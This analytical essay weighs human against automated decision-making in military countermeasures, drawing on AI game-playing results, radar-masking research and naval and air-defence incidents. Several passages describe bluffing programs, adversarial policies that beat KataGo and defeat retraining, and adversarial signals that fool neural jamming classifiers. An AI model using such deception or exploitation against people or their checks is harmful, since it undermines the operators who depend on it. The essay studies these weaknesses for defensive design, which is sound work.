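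Programs have been beating the best human bluffers for almost a decade. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, reports that a program called Libratus outplayed champions at two-player poker in 2017. That game involves relatively little hidden information, since an opponent can hold only 1,326 pairs of cards. Stratego, a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces without showing the other what they are, allows more than 10³³ arrangements. Human players stayed ahead of machines at Stratego until Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues introduced a program called Ataraxos in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025).

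The program Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player of all time. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The games took place over three weeks so that Niemeijer could study the program between them. The researchers told him that it would not adapt to his play, and they paid him extra for wins and draws. Even so, he apparently found no weakness that he could rely on. The program also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

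These scores don't measure how much of the advantage came from deception, because Stratego also rewards memory and calculation. Better evidence comes from Barrage, a shorter version of the game with 8 pieces a side. According to Sokota and colleagues, playing Barrage well requires more risk-taking, bluffing and sandbagging (making a strong piece look weak). A version of Ataraxos won all four of the 50-game series it played against three of the four top-ranked players.

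A more recent result comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game that requires long-term planning with incomplete information and, unlike Stratego, runs in real time. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained for seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18 and topped the public rankings in each of the ten weeks it played. It won 74% and 64% of those games, narrower margins than in Stratego, but against the best opponents available. These results make it hard to maintain that automation can't represent deception.

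### Radars that hide what they want

A few researchers have brought the problem closer to electronic warfare by studying how a radar could conceal its strategy. An adaptive radar has to divide its effort, for example by aiming more power at targets that manoeuvre sharply. An opponent can vary its behaviour, record the radar's responses and work out what the radar is set up to achieve, much as an economist infers a shopper's tastes from purchases at different prices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes using a drone that manoeuvres on purpose to draw informative responses from the radar.

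Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, propose that a radar should sometimes use a slightly inferior setting, chosen so that its real objective explains its behaviour poorly. In their simulations, a small loss of performance was enough to mislead an observer considerably. For one of the two objectives they tried in the same task, the radar had to depart from its best settings by only about a tenth as much as for the other.

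Jain, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information Approach for Masking the Sensing Plan*, applied a related idea to a radar that switches between modes. They report that their method caused the observer larger errors than one that makes the radar's behaviour as random as possible. This suggests that concealing a radar's behaviour is different from randomising it, and that a machine can also calculate how to conceal it.

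The main weakness is that Pattanayak and colleagues assume the observer does not know the radar is masking anything. They leave the contest with a suspicious observer to future work. A good poker bluff, by contrast, works even against an opponent who knows exactly how often the player bluffs. An observer who suspected masking might correct for it, and the simulations do not measure how much protection would remain. The work also concerns the radar, which is usually the aircraft's opponent. But a jammer that adapts also leaves a record of its choices, so it may need the same kind of protection.

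### When the enemy adds a column

The game results may not carry over to war, mainly because the rules of a game are complete. Both Stratego players know which pieces exist and how each one moves. Sokota and colleagues claim only that practical systems are within reach for problems where people can build "fast, accurate simulators". Their simulator performs millions of updates a second, and the one that Straka and colleagues released exceeds 40 million frames a second. Missile defence can have fast simulators, but nobody can be sure they are accurate because validated threat models are scarce.

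A mixed strategy's guarantee applies only to the seekers included in the game. Suppose that in the two-response game the enemy secretly develops a new seeker, C, against which response A gives a 0.2 probability of survival and response B gives 0.5. Using A 40% of the time now gives 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.38 against C. That mix was the best strategy against the seekers the designers knew about, but it is now worse than always using B, which still guarantees 0.4. A designer who knew about C would have used A only one time in eight and guaranteed 0.46.

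Ataraxos and the Generals.io program learned by playing against themselves, where losing did no harm and the result was clear. An air force can't fight a war thousands of times to see which ruses work, and it may not be able to tell whether a decoy worked. Success is also harder to score, because the score has to account for harm to other ships.

Human operators face some of these problems too. They train in exercises with known rules, against colleagues who fly their own side's aircraft. The case for the human operator must be that people transfer what they know to unfamiliar situations better than programs do. That is plausible, since a pilot can draw on a lifetime of experience outside the cockpit, but the experiments on games don't test it, because they put people and machines in the same fixed game, which favors the machine.

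### An ambush over North Vietnam

Inventing a ruse is harder than bluffing at the right rate, but machines have done an easy version of it. The poker program Libratus beat its opponents partly with "overbets", bets much larger than the pot, which top players did not use at the time. *AI Finds A Way* reasonably treats this as evidence that programs rewarded for winning can produce new knowledge. Because the paper is a collection of anecdotes, however, it can show that such inventions happen but not how often. Overbets were also already legal, so Libratus was finding a new use for an existing move. Most human ruses in war involve recognizing a possible move that had not been considered one.

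Operation Bolo, an American ambush on 2 January 1967, is a good example of deception. North Vietnamese MiG-21 fighters had been attacking F-105s, which were heavily loaded with bombs, and avoiding F-4s, which could fight back. A wing of F-4s commanded by Colonel Robin Olds imitated F-105s by flying towards Hanoi on their usual routes, at their usual speeds and with their radio call signs. The F-4s also carried a type of jamming pod that only F-105s had carried until then. The MiGs came up to attack F-105s and met the F-4s instead. The US Air Force credited Olds's force with shooting down seven MiG-21s without loss.

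The defenders had learned to recognise F-105s by their habits, and the planners imitated those habits to lure them. A program choosing among jamming techniques could not have produced this plan, because call signs and routes would not have been among its options. It might have found the ruse if someone had given it those options and a realistic simulation of the North Vietnamese controllers. But then a person would already have had the important idea, that a jamming pod's signal could persuade the enemy that the aircraft carrying it was a bomber.

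Operation Bolo supports keeping inventive people involved in planning, but it is weaker evidence for relying on an operator in the last seconds before impact. Olds and his staff had days to plan it, and it was an ambush, not a defence against a missile in flight. A pilot with 3 seconds to respond will almost certainly use a trick that somebody worked out earlier, or none.

### The same route every night

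People can also be predictable. In December 1972 the United States bombed the area around Hanoi for eleven days in a campaign called Linebacker II. The B-52 bombers relied on chaff and their own jammers for protection against surface-to-air missiles. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *B-52s and Linebacker II*, the wind blew the chaff away, and the sharp turn they made after releasing their bombs pointed their jammers in the wrong direction. They also flew the same routes every night.

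*Patterns and Predictability* describes the third night, 20–21 December, when the plan sent 72 bombers in a single line against the same targets, at the same times and heights as before. After the first wave lost three bombers, the second wave turned back, but headquarters ordered the third to continue along the same line. The force lost six B-52s that night, one in twelve. The enemy had shot down three on the first night and none on the second, so a planner who looked only at the latest results might have thought the route was safe.

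The crews had seen the problem. HistoryNet reports that officers at one briefing said the common routes and heights were there "for ease of planning". One airman replied that they made it easy for the enemy to track the bombers and shoot them down. Brigadier General Glenn Sullivan, who commanded an air division based in Thailand, listened to such complaints and passed them on, at first without result. The bombers belonged to Strategic Air Command, which controlled the raids from its headquarters in Nebraska. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Linebacker II* reports that the headquarters had also ordered crews not to evade missiles or fighters on the long run to the target.

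The planners changed tactics during a pause at Christmas. From 26 December the bombers approached along several routes and made gentler turns, and the crews could evade missiles except on the bomb run. The Americans lost eleven B-52s before the pause. The Air Force Historical Support Division's *1972* puts the campaign total at fifteen, so four were lost after it. The new routes probably helped, but the Americans had also started to attack missile stores and airfields, and nobody can separate the two effects using these totals.

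The people in the aircraft judged the situation correctly, so the raids were not simply a failure of human judgement. The men who could change the plan were thousands of miles away and had a reason to repeat it. Software would remove much of that reason. A computer could draw up dozens of different approaches, check that no two bombers would collide and choose among them at random, without waiting for a night of heavy losses. In this case, software would probably have surprised the defenders more than the human planners did.

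The North Vietnamese missile crews are better evidence for the value of an operator who can think. Jamming had made it hard to guide missiles by radar. The museum reports that fighter pilots therefore radioed the bombers' height to the ground, and the crews launched unguided missiles at where they expected the bombers to be. An automatic launcher that needed a radar track before firing would not have fired. The crews found a way to attack that their equipment was not designed for, though it could work only because the bombers were where the crews expected them.

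### False alarms on purpose

An enemy who can imitate the signal that triggers an automatic defence can make the system waste decoys, reveal its position or jam at a bad moment. The helicopter described earlier, with enough flares for ten responses, had a 28% chance of running out during a four-hour flight if false alarms came at random. An enemy who could cause false alarms at will would need only ten to use up the flares.

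The arithmetic of bluffing also applies when the enemy is the bluffer. On the scale used earlier, a prompt response to a real missile is worth 900. If flares are scarce enough that a wasted response counts as a loss of 100, the system should respond only while at least one alarm in ten is real, because at that point the expected gain (0.1 × 900) equals the expected loss (0.9 × 100). An enemy who can stage nine false attacks for each real one therefore removes the benefit of the flares, whether the system keeps responding or stops. The same calculation applies to a human operator. A second kind of evidence would help either of them, such as an infrared sensor that checks an ultraviolet one, because it is harder to imitate both.

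An enemy can also mislead a system that learns in flight about which responses work. In the earlier example of a learning jammer, a radar visibly changed its behaviour on 70% of attempts if the jamming worked and 40% if it didn't. If the radar's operators made it change on 70% of attempts when the jamming was useless, the jammer would assign a 95% probability that a useless response worked after about 16 attempts, the same number it would need to recognise a good one. Limiting the jammer to responses that people have tested does not solve this, because it can still learn to prefer the wrong one.

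Researchers have known for years that small, carefully chosen changes to an input can make machine-learning classifiers misidentify it, sometimes in ways that seem bizarre to a person. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, study this danger for radars that use deep neural networks to recognise jamming. They say that earlier attacks designed for one network often failed against another, and that the distortion a signal picks up on its way to the receiver tended to spoil the effect. They claim to have reduced both problems. If that holds up outside the laboratory, designers of warning receivers should also worry, because their software has to identify signals that an enemy controls.

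### How a superhuman player loses

Strong average performance does not protect an automated system from an opponent that targets its weaknesses. The clearest evidence comes from Go, a board game with simple rules and no hidden information. KataGo, one of the best Go programs, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs specifically to beat KataGo, and these won more than 97% of their games against it. They won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Human experts could learn the method and use it without a computer, and it also worked against other strong Go programs.

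Retraining a program on a trick that has beaten it does not necessarily protect it from new attacks. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested two forms of this retraining and a different network design. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new program trained against the improved version, and most of the new attacks were variations on the old one. Go is about as favourable a setting as possible for such defences, with perfect simulation and unlimited practice, so a defensive aids suite with a learned classifier is unlikely to do better.

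This result also changes how to interpret the Stratego match, because Niemeijer had only 20 games to find a weakness. A program trained to look for weaknesses can play vastly more, and KataGo also looked unbeatable until researchers built such a program. To do the same, an enemy would need access to something like the defender's software. That is a real obstacle, but forces lose equipment in battle, and a dispenser in service with 30 countries is hard to keep secret. Once the enemy has found a trick, it will probably work on every aircraft that runs the same software. Foster similarly argues that experience against one copy of a language model could help an opponent exploit the others.

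Crews vary more than copies of a program do, but they can also be deceived. The North Vietnamese who fell for Operation Bolo were trained controllers and pilots. They trusted call signs and jamming pods because those signs had always been right before, so long practice made them easier to fool. An operator who has watched a warning system raise nine false alarms may ignore the tenth, as the enemy hopes.

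Using a person and a machine together helps if different things fool them. If a false signal deceives each of them 30% of the time and their errors are independent, it would deceive both only 9% of the time. But if each recognises 90% of real missiles, they would agree on only 81%, so requiring agreement means missing more of them. Their errors are also seldom independent, because the operator usually sees a display that the machine has filled in. The operator adds most when he or she has information that the enemy's signal can't affect, such as a view out of the window or a call from another ship whose crew sees nothing there.

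## What happened in combat when people or machines decided?

Information that an enemy can't fake is useful only if it reaches someone who acts on it. Official inquiries provide the best evidence of how often that happens under attack, because investigators can compare a ship's or battery's recordings with what its crew believed at the time. In some of the cases below, missiles hit ships whose crews had not used their defences. In others, crews or computers fired at friendly or civilian aircraft.

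### Defences that nobody used

On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, an Argentine patrol aircraft detected the British destroyer HMS Sheffield just after 07:50 and tracked her position, according to Key Military's *HMS Sheffield Tragedy*. Two strike aircraft took off at 09:45 and each fired an Exocet missile at around 11:00. One missile hit Sheffield and killed 20 of her crew.

The crew of another destroyer, HMS Glasgow, had detected the strike aircraft's radars, warned the other ships and fired chaff, but Sheffield's crew fired none. Sheffield's warning receiver was of little use because the ship was transmitting on a satellite link that interfered with it. Officers on the carrier HMS Invincible, who coordinated the force's air defence, discounted Glasgow's warning after a run of false alarms.

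Beedall, in *Peace and the Royal Navy*, summarises what the Board of Inquiry found aboard Sheffield. The anti-air warfare officer was having a coffee in the wardroom, and his assistant had gone to the toilet. The officer still on duty in the operations room did not react to Glasgow's warning, which the Board blamed partly on inexperience but more on inadequacy. The officers on the bridge watched the missiles approach but did not alert the ship. The Board thought that a quick and correct response might have foiled the attack.

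According to an archive's description, the Ministry of Defence's *Countermeasures to Exocet*, a minute written after the attack, mentions chaff and jamming by helicopter, calls hard-kill weapons ineffective, and stresses the need for early warning. But Sheffield had early warning from Glasgow. An automatic chaff launcher relying on Sheffield's own receiver would probably have done no better than her crew, because the satellite link had impaired the receiver. To save the ship, the launcher would have had to act on Glasgow's detection.

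Five years later, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocets without provocation at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 of her crew. The findings of the U.S. Navy's June 1987 investigation, released under the Freedom of Information Act (U.S. Navy, 2018), detail the last minutes. The tactical action officer, who was in charge of the ship's defence in the captain's absence, knew about the jet because the captain had told him at 20:15 to keep a close eye on it.

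| Local time, 17 May 1987 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:01 | Stark's radar picks up the jet, and an operator tracks it from then on |
| 21:02 | An operator tells the tactical action officer that the jet will pass within 4 nautical miles |
| 21:03 | With the jet 43 nautical miles away, the operator asks to radio a warning, and the officer tells him to wait |
| 21:05 | The jet turns towards the ship at 32.5 nautical miles, and nobody in the combat information centre notices |
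| 21:07 | The jet fires its first missile; a lookout reports a bright light, at first identified as a vessel; the officer notices the turn and sends for the captain |
| 21:08 | The jet fires again; Stark radios two warnings; a sailor goes on deck to arm the chaff launchers, which takes 45 seconds |
| 21:09 | A lookout reports an incoming missile, but the report does not reach the officer; the first missile hits, and the second follows within 30 seconds |

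Stark never fired a weapon or used a countermeasure, and her Phalanx gun stayed in standby throughout the attack. The technician who operated the gun had gone to the toilet at 20:50 without telling the tactical action officer. The weapons control officer's position was also unstaffed, and the officer who came to fill it had to ask the ship's second-in-command to give up the seat.

The electronic warfare equipment gave a warning, but its signals were ambiguous. The crew had judged that the jet was using its radar to search, not to prepare to fire, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* adds that around the time of the second launch an operator heard the radar lock on to the ship again for seven to ten seconds and then stop. The pilot had fired, but the silence could also have meant that he had lost interest.

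The Navy blacked out the investigators' opinions in the released file, but the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports that they blamed serious command deficiencies and thought the ship could have defended herself if the crew had used her combat system properly. The Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar* reports that the captain, Glenn Brindel, admitted deficiencies in the watch but blamed the radars and electronics. The findings partly support him. The automatic aircraft-tracking equipment was out of order, and the Phalanx had intermittently failed a test because of a badly connected wire. But the crew had the jet on radar for about eight minutes, so they had enough information to respond. A congressional committee was more cautious than the Navy's investigators. Its report, quoted by Time, said that nothing would have ruled out a hit,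 but that measures the crew did not take could have made one less likely.

Brindel had a reason for keeping the gun out of automatic. In Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, he explains that in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. That is a good reason to hold back a gun, but it doesn't apply to chaff. Suppose a prompt response of either kind halves the chance of a hit, and count a hit as a loss of 1,000, as in the earlier examples. If a needless chaff launch costs 1, launching makes sense once the chance of an attack, p, satisfies

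500p > 1 − p

or about one in 500. If needlessly firing the gun costs 1,000, because it may kill a friendly pilot, the 1 on the right becomes 1,000 and p has to exceed two thirds. An armed jet heading for the ship might well justify chaff minutes before it justifies the gun.

Automatic release alone would not have launched that chaff, because the launchers were unarmed and somebody had to go on deck to arm them. If a sailor had gone at 21:03, the launchers would have been ready about three minutes before the first missile left the jet. Even in automatic, the gun might not have stopped the missiles, because they came from 30 degrees off the port bow and the Phalanx on this class of frigate is near the stern, behind the superstructure. The investigators note that Stark never turned to give her weapons a clear line of fire. An automatic gun would have needed a person or another machine to turn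 the ship.

On 14 July 2006, Hezbollah fired a Chinese-designed anti-ship missile from the shore and hit the Israeli corvette INS Hanit off Beirut, killing four sailors. The Hanit had some of the best defences of any ship its size. According to Israeli press reports of the navy's inquiry, the automatic defences were not active, partly because naval officers did not believe that Hezbollah had such a missile. Some accounts add that an officer had switched off part of the system without telling the captain, and that the crew were worried about hitting Israeli aircraft overhead.

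Andrews and colleagues cite Stark and Hanit as evidence that warships need electronic warfare systems integrated with their weapons. Better integration would have helped Stark, where the lookout's report never reached the officer who needed it. It would have done little for Hanit, whose crew thought there was no threat and left the defences inactive. Automatic systems still depend on people deciding in advance when to use them, and Hanit's crew decided wrongly before the missile was launched.

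### Correct data, wrong reports

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport used by both civil and military aircraft. Seven minutes later, Vincennes fired two missiles at the Airbus, killing all 290 people aboard.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded data that investigators could compare with what the crew reported. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the Airbus had climbed steadily inside a civil airway while its transponder sent a civil code. Crew members had told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a military code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters.

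The military code probably came from another aircraft. To read a transponder, an operator chose an area for the equipment to query, and that area did not follow a moving target. The operator apparently left it over the airport for about 90 seconds after the Airbus had gone, long enough to pick up a military aircraft on the ground. The altitude reports are harder to explain because the consoles showed the correct figures. The investigators suspected that stress had distorted how people read them.

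Rogers had 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, according to Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. That is far longer than the "4-second" veto in the 2009 simulation, but Rogers spent that time fighting a gun battle and hearing false reports. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides was watching the same aircraft and decided that it was not a threat, partly because his ship had detected no signals from a fighter's radar and partly because F-14s had no known ability to attack ships. People who want a thinking operator hope for this kind of reasoning, which uses both a missing signal and general knowledge of the enemy, but the Sides captain did not have to fight a gun battle at the same time.

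A computer that applied a firing rule directly to the recorded data would probably not have fired on the airliner if the rule excluded climbing aircraft with civil codes. A navy might not have accepted that rule, because an enemy who knew it could send a fighter up with a civil code. If the rule had relied on the crew's identification of the aircraft, the computer would have fired too. A modest change to the displays might have been enough to prevent the attack. The investigators recommended showing altitude on the large screens, where an officer who heard "descending" could have seen that the aircraft was climbing.

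### When the computer named the target

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing the three airmen aboard them. Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its computer classifies what the radar detects, and in automatic mode it can also launch missiles.

The British aircraft was a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. British investigators, who published their summary in 2004, found that the Patriot computer had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for this class were broad because they were based on missiles from all over the world rather than on those Iraq might use. The battery queried the Tornado's transponder and got no reply, probably because the transponder had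 failed. The Patriot crew then had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

The battery had a human in the loop, but the crew had no good source of information apart from the computer. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general rather than spotting false alarms. A better-informed crew might have asked who could be firing anti-radiation missiles at them, since such missiles usually come from aircraft and the Iraqi air force was not flying. The investigators also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. In a real attack, though, a missile could have destroyed their radar and perhaps killed them while they waited.

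Afterwards, Patriot crews kept their launchers in standby. On 2 April a computer falsely reported an incoming ballistic missile. By later accounts, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently as a precaution, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready. Its missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White. Keeping the launchers in standby was sensible, but the crew don't seem to have realised that making them ready would allow the system to fire.

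On 24 March, between those incidents, the pilot of an American F-16 learned that a radar was tracking his aircraft. He mistook it for a hostile radar and fired an anti-radiation missile, which destroyed the radar of a Patriot battery but hurt nobody. Of the cases here, this may be the closest to a false match in a threat library, and a person decided to fire.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The panel thought this suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles during the war, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles and probably destroyed them all. It also shot down two friendly aircraft, which amounted to about one loss per 20,000 sorties but two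 of the roughly eleven targets it fired at. The panel wanted operators to have more control. That would help only if operators also had the independent information that the battery near Kuwait lacked, since the crew there had already had a chance to reject the engagement.

### The Red Sea

In the best-documented case from the recent fighting in the Red Sea, USS Gettysburg mistakenly fired on two F/A-18s from its own carrier, USS Harry S. Truman, in December 2024. It shot down one jet, and both crew members ejected and survived, one with minor injuries, as Associated Press (2024) reported that day.

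The timing helps to explain the mistake. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ships had entered the Red Sea only seven days earlier and had launched their first attack on Houthi targets in Yemen a few hours before. The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. According to The Washington Times (2025), jets were returning from the attack at about the same time, and the cruiser's crew mistook one for another missile. A returning jet flies towards its carrier, as an anti-ship missile would, so the crew could not tell them apart by direction.

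Besides the captain's poor grasp of the situation, the investigators found causes that went back well before that night. Their 152-page report describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to Air Force Times. The Navy's summary, reproduced by SeaWaves, lists a lack of integrated training first. The Navy uses the code word "Bittersweet" to warn of possible friendly fire, but by the time commanders saw the danger, it was too late to send the warning. Officials called this incident and three others on the same deployment preventable despite the constant threat of attack, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

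According to a Business Insider report reposted by Ubirata Online, Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it. If this is right, requiring a human decision to fire may have saved an aircraft even on a night when the crew's judgement was poor. It would also mean that the crew wrongly treated at least three aircraft as threats and stopped themselves in only a third of those cases. That is far below the 0.8 in the earlier example, but three aircraft on one night are too few to estimate the share reliably.

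European ships had trouble too. In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at a drone that press accounts identified as an American Reaper. The drone turned out not to be hostile, and both missiles missed. The following month, a fault kept the Danish frigate Iver Huitfeldt from launching her air-defence missiles for about half an hour during a drone attack, so her crew used guns instead. The Danish case is a reason to keep a trained crew even aboard a highly automated ship, but the crew needed the skill to fight without the missile system more than they needed the power to approve its use.

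### What the opposite arrangement would probably have done

The next table swaps people and machines as the decision-maker in each case. The last column is a judgement, since nobody can rerun the attacks.

| Case | Arrangement on the day | Opposite arrangement | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield, 1982 | Crew had to launch chaff | Automatic chaff | No better using her own receiver; a fair chance of escape if it acted on Glasgow's warning |
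| Stark, 1987 | Gun in standby, chaff launchers unarmed | Both ready and automatic | Chaff probably launched in time; gun perhaps blocked by the ship's structure |
| Hanit, 2006 | Automatic defences inactive | Automatic defences on | A good chance of stopping the missile, with some risk to Israeli aircraft |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Captain decided, on false reports | Automatic firing based on recorded data | Airliner probably survives, unless the rule relies on the crew's identification |
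| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Crew approved the computer's classification | Automatic firing | Same result, perhaps sooner |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic firing once launchers were ready | Crew approves each launch | Pilot may survive if the crew can check the track another way |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Crew decided to fire | Automatic firing | Unclear; depends on how the computer had classified the jets |

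Automation looks best in the first three cases, in which people did nothing, but even there someone would have had to prepare it. The four cases of wrongful firing are less clear. Replacing people with a computer might have saved the airliner, but probably not the Tornado. In both cases, the outcome depended on whether the person or machine making the decision had correct information. Captain Rogers heard false reports even though his ship had the correct data. The Patriot crew received an accurate report of their computer's wrong conclusion.

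The table also counts the effect of each reversal on only one night. If Stark had kept her Phalanx in automatic throughout her time in the Gulf, it might have saved her on 17 May, or shot down a friendly helicopter in April. Brindel was choosing a setting for months of patrols on which nearly every aircraft was harmless, and a fair test would count the harm on those days too. This objection is weaker for automatic chaff. Launching it needlessly mainly endangers other ships, as the cases of Atlantic Conveyor and USS Jarrett's gun showed, and for much of a patrol there may be none close by.

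### The attacks that nobody investigates

These cases are skewed toward failures, because navies hold formal inquiries when people die or aircraft are lost but rarely publish anything when a dispenser releases its flares and a missile misses. USS Gravely's close call with a Houthi missile is an exception, made public by the press. Countermeasures under human control have also had successes that went unrecorded. In the naval battles of October 1973, Arab missile boats fired about 50 missiles at Israeli boats that were using jamming and chaff, and none hit. Those battles are famous because they were the first of their kind, but few later successes have had as much attention.

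Counting the failures in published inquiries can therefore give the wrong answer. Suppose automatic defences meet 900 missiles and fail against nine, while crews acting by hand meet 100 and fail against five. There would be nine inquiries into automatic failures and five into human ones, although the automatic defences failed 1% of the time and the crews 5%. Comparing the two requires the number of attacks each faced, which only the armed forces have for most of these systems.

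Secrecy makes the sample worse for this subject. When Britain first published the findings on Sheffield, the minister responsible said he had withheld information whose release could harm the forces' capability, according to MercoPress' *Findings into the loss of HMS Sheffield become public* (2006). The released file on Stark has gaps in the findings for the last few minutes before the missiles hit. Censors are especially likely to remove details of jammers and warning receivers, so the public record probably covers unattended posts better than the performance of the electronic equipment.

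The cases of wrongful firing also involve interceptors, so they are only an analogy for jamming and decoys. Vincennes, the Patriot batteries and Gettysburg all fired weapons that can kill people hit by mistake. Their misidentifications are relevant because a defensive aids suite can misread a radar just as easily, but such an error would usually do much less damage. If Gettysburg had responded to the two jets with chaff, the Navy would probably have lost only the chaff, unless another ship's automatic gun had fired at the chaff.

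## How well do people supervise automated defences, and which arrangements help?

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to question their computer's classification, but they accepted it and fired. People who supervise automation often make this kind of mistake. Psychologists have found several causes, and each needs a different remedy.

Automation bias and complacency are different causes of poor supervision. Automation bias is the tendency to act on a machine's advice, or its lack of an alert, without adequate checking. Suppose the screen at a ship's electronic warfare console labels a signal as a fishing boat's radar. An operator with automation bias sees that the bearing is changing far too fast for a boat, but gives this too little weight and accepts the label. A complacent operator never looks at the bearing, because the labels have been right all week.

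Loss of situation awareness can affect even an operator who is watching closely. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) cites the psychologist Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness as perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. An operator whose computer does all the tracking may see every symbol on the screen and still not realise that two of them will reach the ship together. Skills decay over months. An operator who once analysed signals by hand forgets how, and then can't tell whether the computer's analysis is sensible.

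Designers need to distinguish complacency from automation bias, because a remedy for one may not help with the other. Showing the bearing rate beside the label might help a biased operator, but it won't help one who isn't looking at the screen. The two problems do overlap, and Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, treat them as one condition. Similarly, practice in analysing signals restores a lost skill without telling the operator what has happened in the past ten minutes.

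### Experiments on bias and complacency

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulator while watching its gauges. Some had a computer that pointed out important events. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right but the computer was not. Students with the computer missed 41% of the events it failed to point out, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the computer recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, 65% of responses followed the computer.

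For a defensive aids suite, the result for missed threats is more worrying than the result for wrong warnings. A crew may catch a wrong warning because they can check it, but if the suite misses a missile, the display shows them nothing to check.

Complacency depends on what else the person has to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had volunteers fly a simulator while automation monitored the engines. The volunteers noticed 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it alternated between high and low. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures. A helicopter pilot who is also avoiding hills should therefore be more prone to complacency than the AN/SLQ-32 operator, who has no other task. The ship's operator is more likely to suffer from boredom. Hawley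 and colleagues report that even highly motivated people struggle to keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Designers sometimes require operators to keep a log to stay alert, but operators can fill it in without thinking.

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) reports the experiment closest to a military decision among these. Eighteen participants matched enemy targets with friendly weapons under time pressure. One version of the computer only organised the relevant information, and three others ranked or recommended pairings. The computer was right either 80% or 60% of the time. When it was right, participants decided faster. At 80% reliability, the computer's errors reduced accuracy more when it gave recommendations than when it only organised information.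 At 60% reliability, errors in both kinds of help reduced accuracy. The researchers advised designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations to give people tools for inspecting the raw data.

Hawley and colleagues made the same point before that paper appeared, calling it an irony that more reliable automation does more damage when it fails. The more reliable system can still be the better choice. Suppose one suite misidentifies 20% of signals and its operator catches 60% of the errors, while another misidentifies 2% and its more trusting operator catches only 20%. Errors get past the first operator on 8% of signals and past the second on 1.6%. However, the rarity of the second suite's errors gives less protection against an enemy who can cause them deliberately.

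*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. It ranked arrangements by degree of automation, which rises when a computer takes on later stages of a task, such as choosing an action, or does more within one stage. More automation improved routine performance and, less clearly, reduced workload. But it also reduced situation awareness and made people perform worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely when the computer went from helping to analyse information to helping to select an action.

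In a defensive aids suite, that boundary lies between identifying a missile and recommending a response to it. Semi-automatic dispensers are already past it, because they choose the response. A suite that stopped at identification might keep its operator more aware of the situation, but the operator would have to pick a flare program in the seconds available. For a helicopter under fire from a kilometre away, the time lost would almost certainly matter more than the extra awareness.

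The finding may not hold for experienced professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, report that licensed nuclear operators in a realistic plant simulator did not show the expected trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study did not properly test what happens when automation fails. The dispute will probably last until researchers test more professional crews, who are hard to recruit for experiments.

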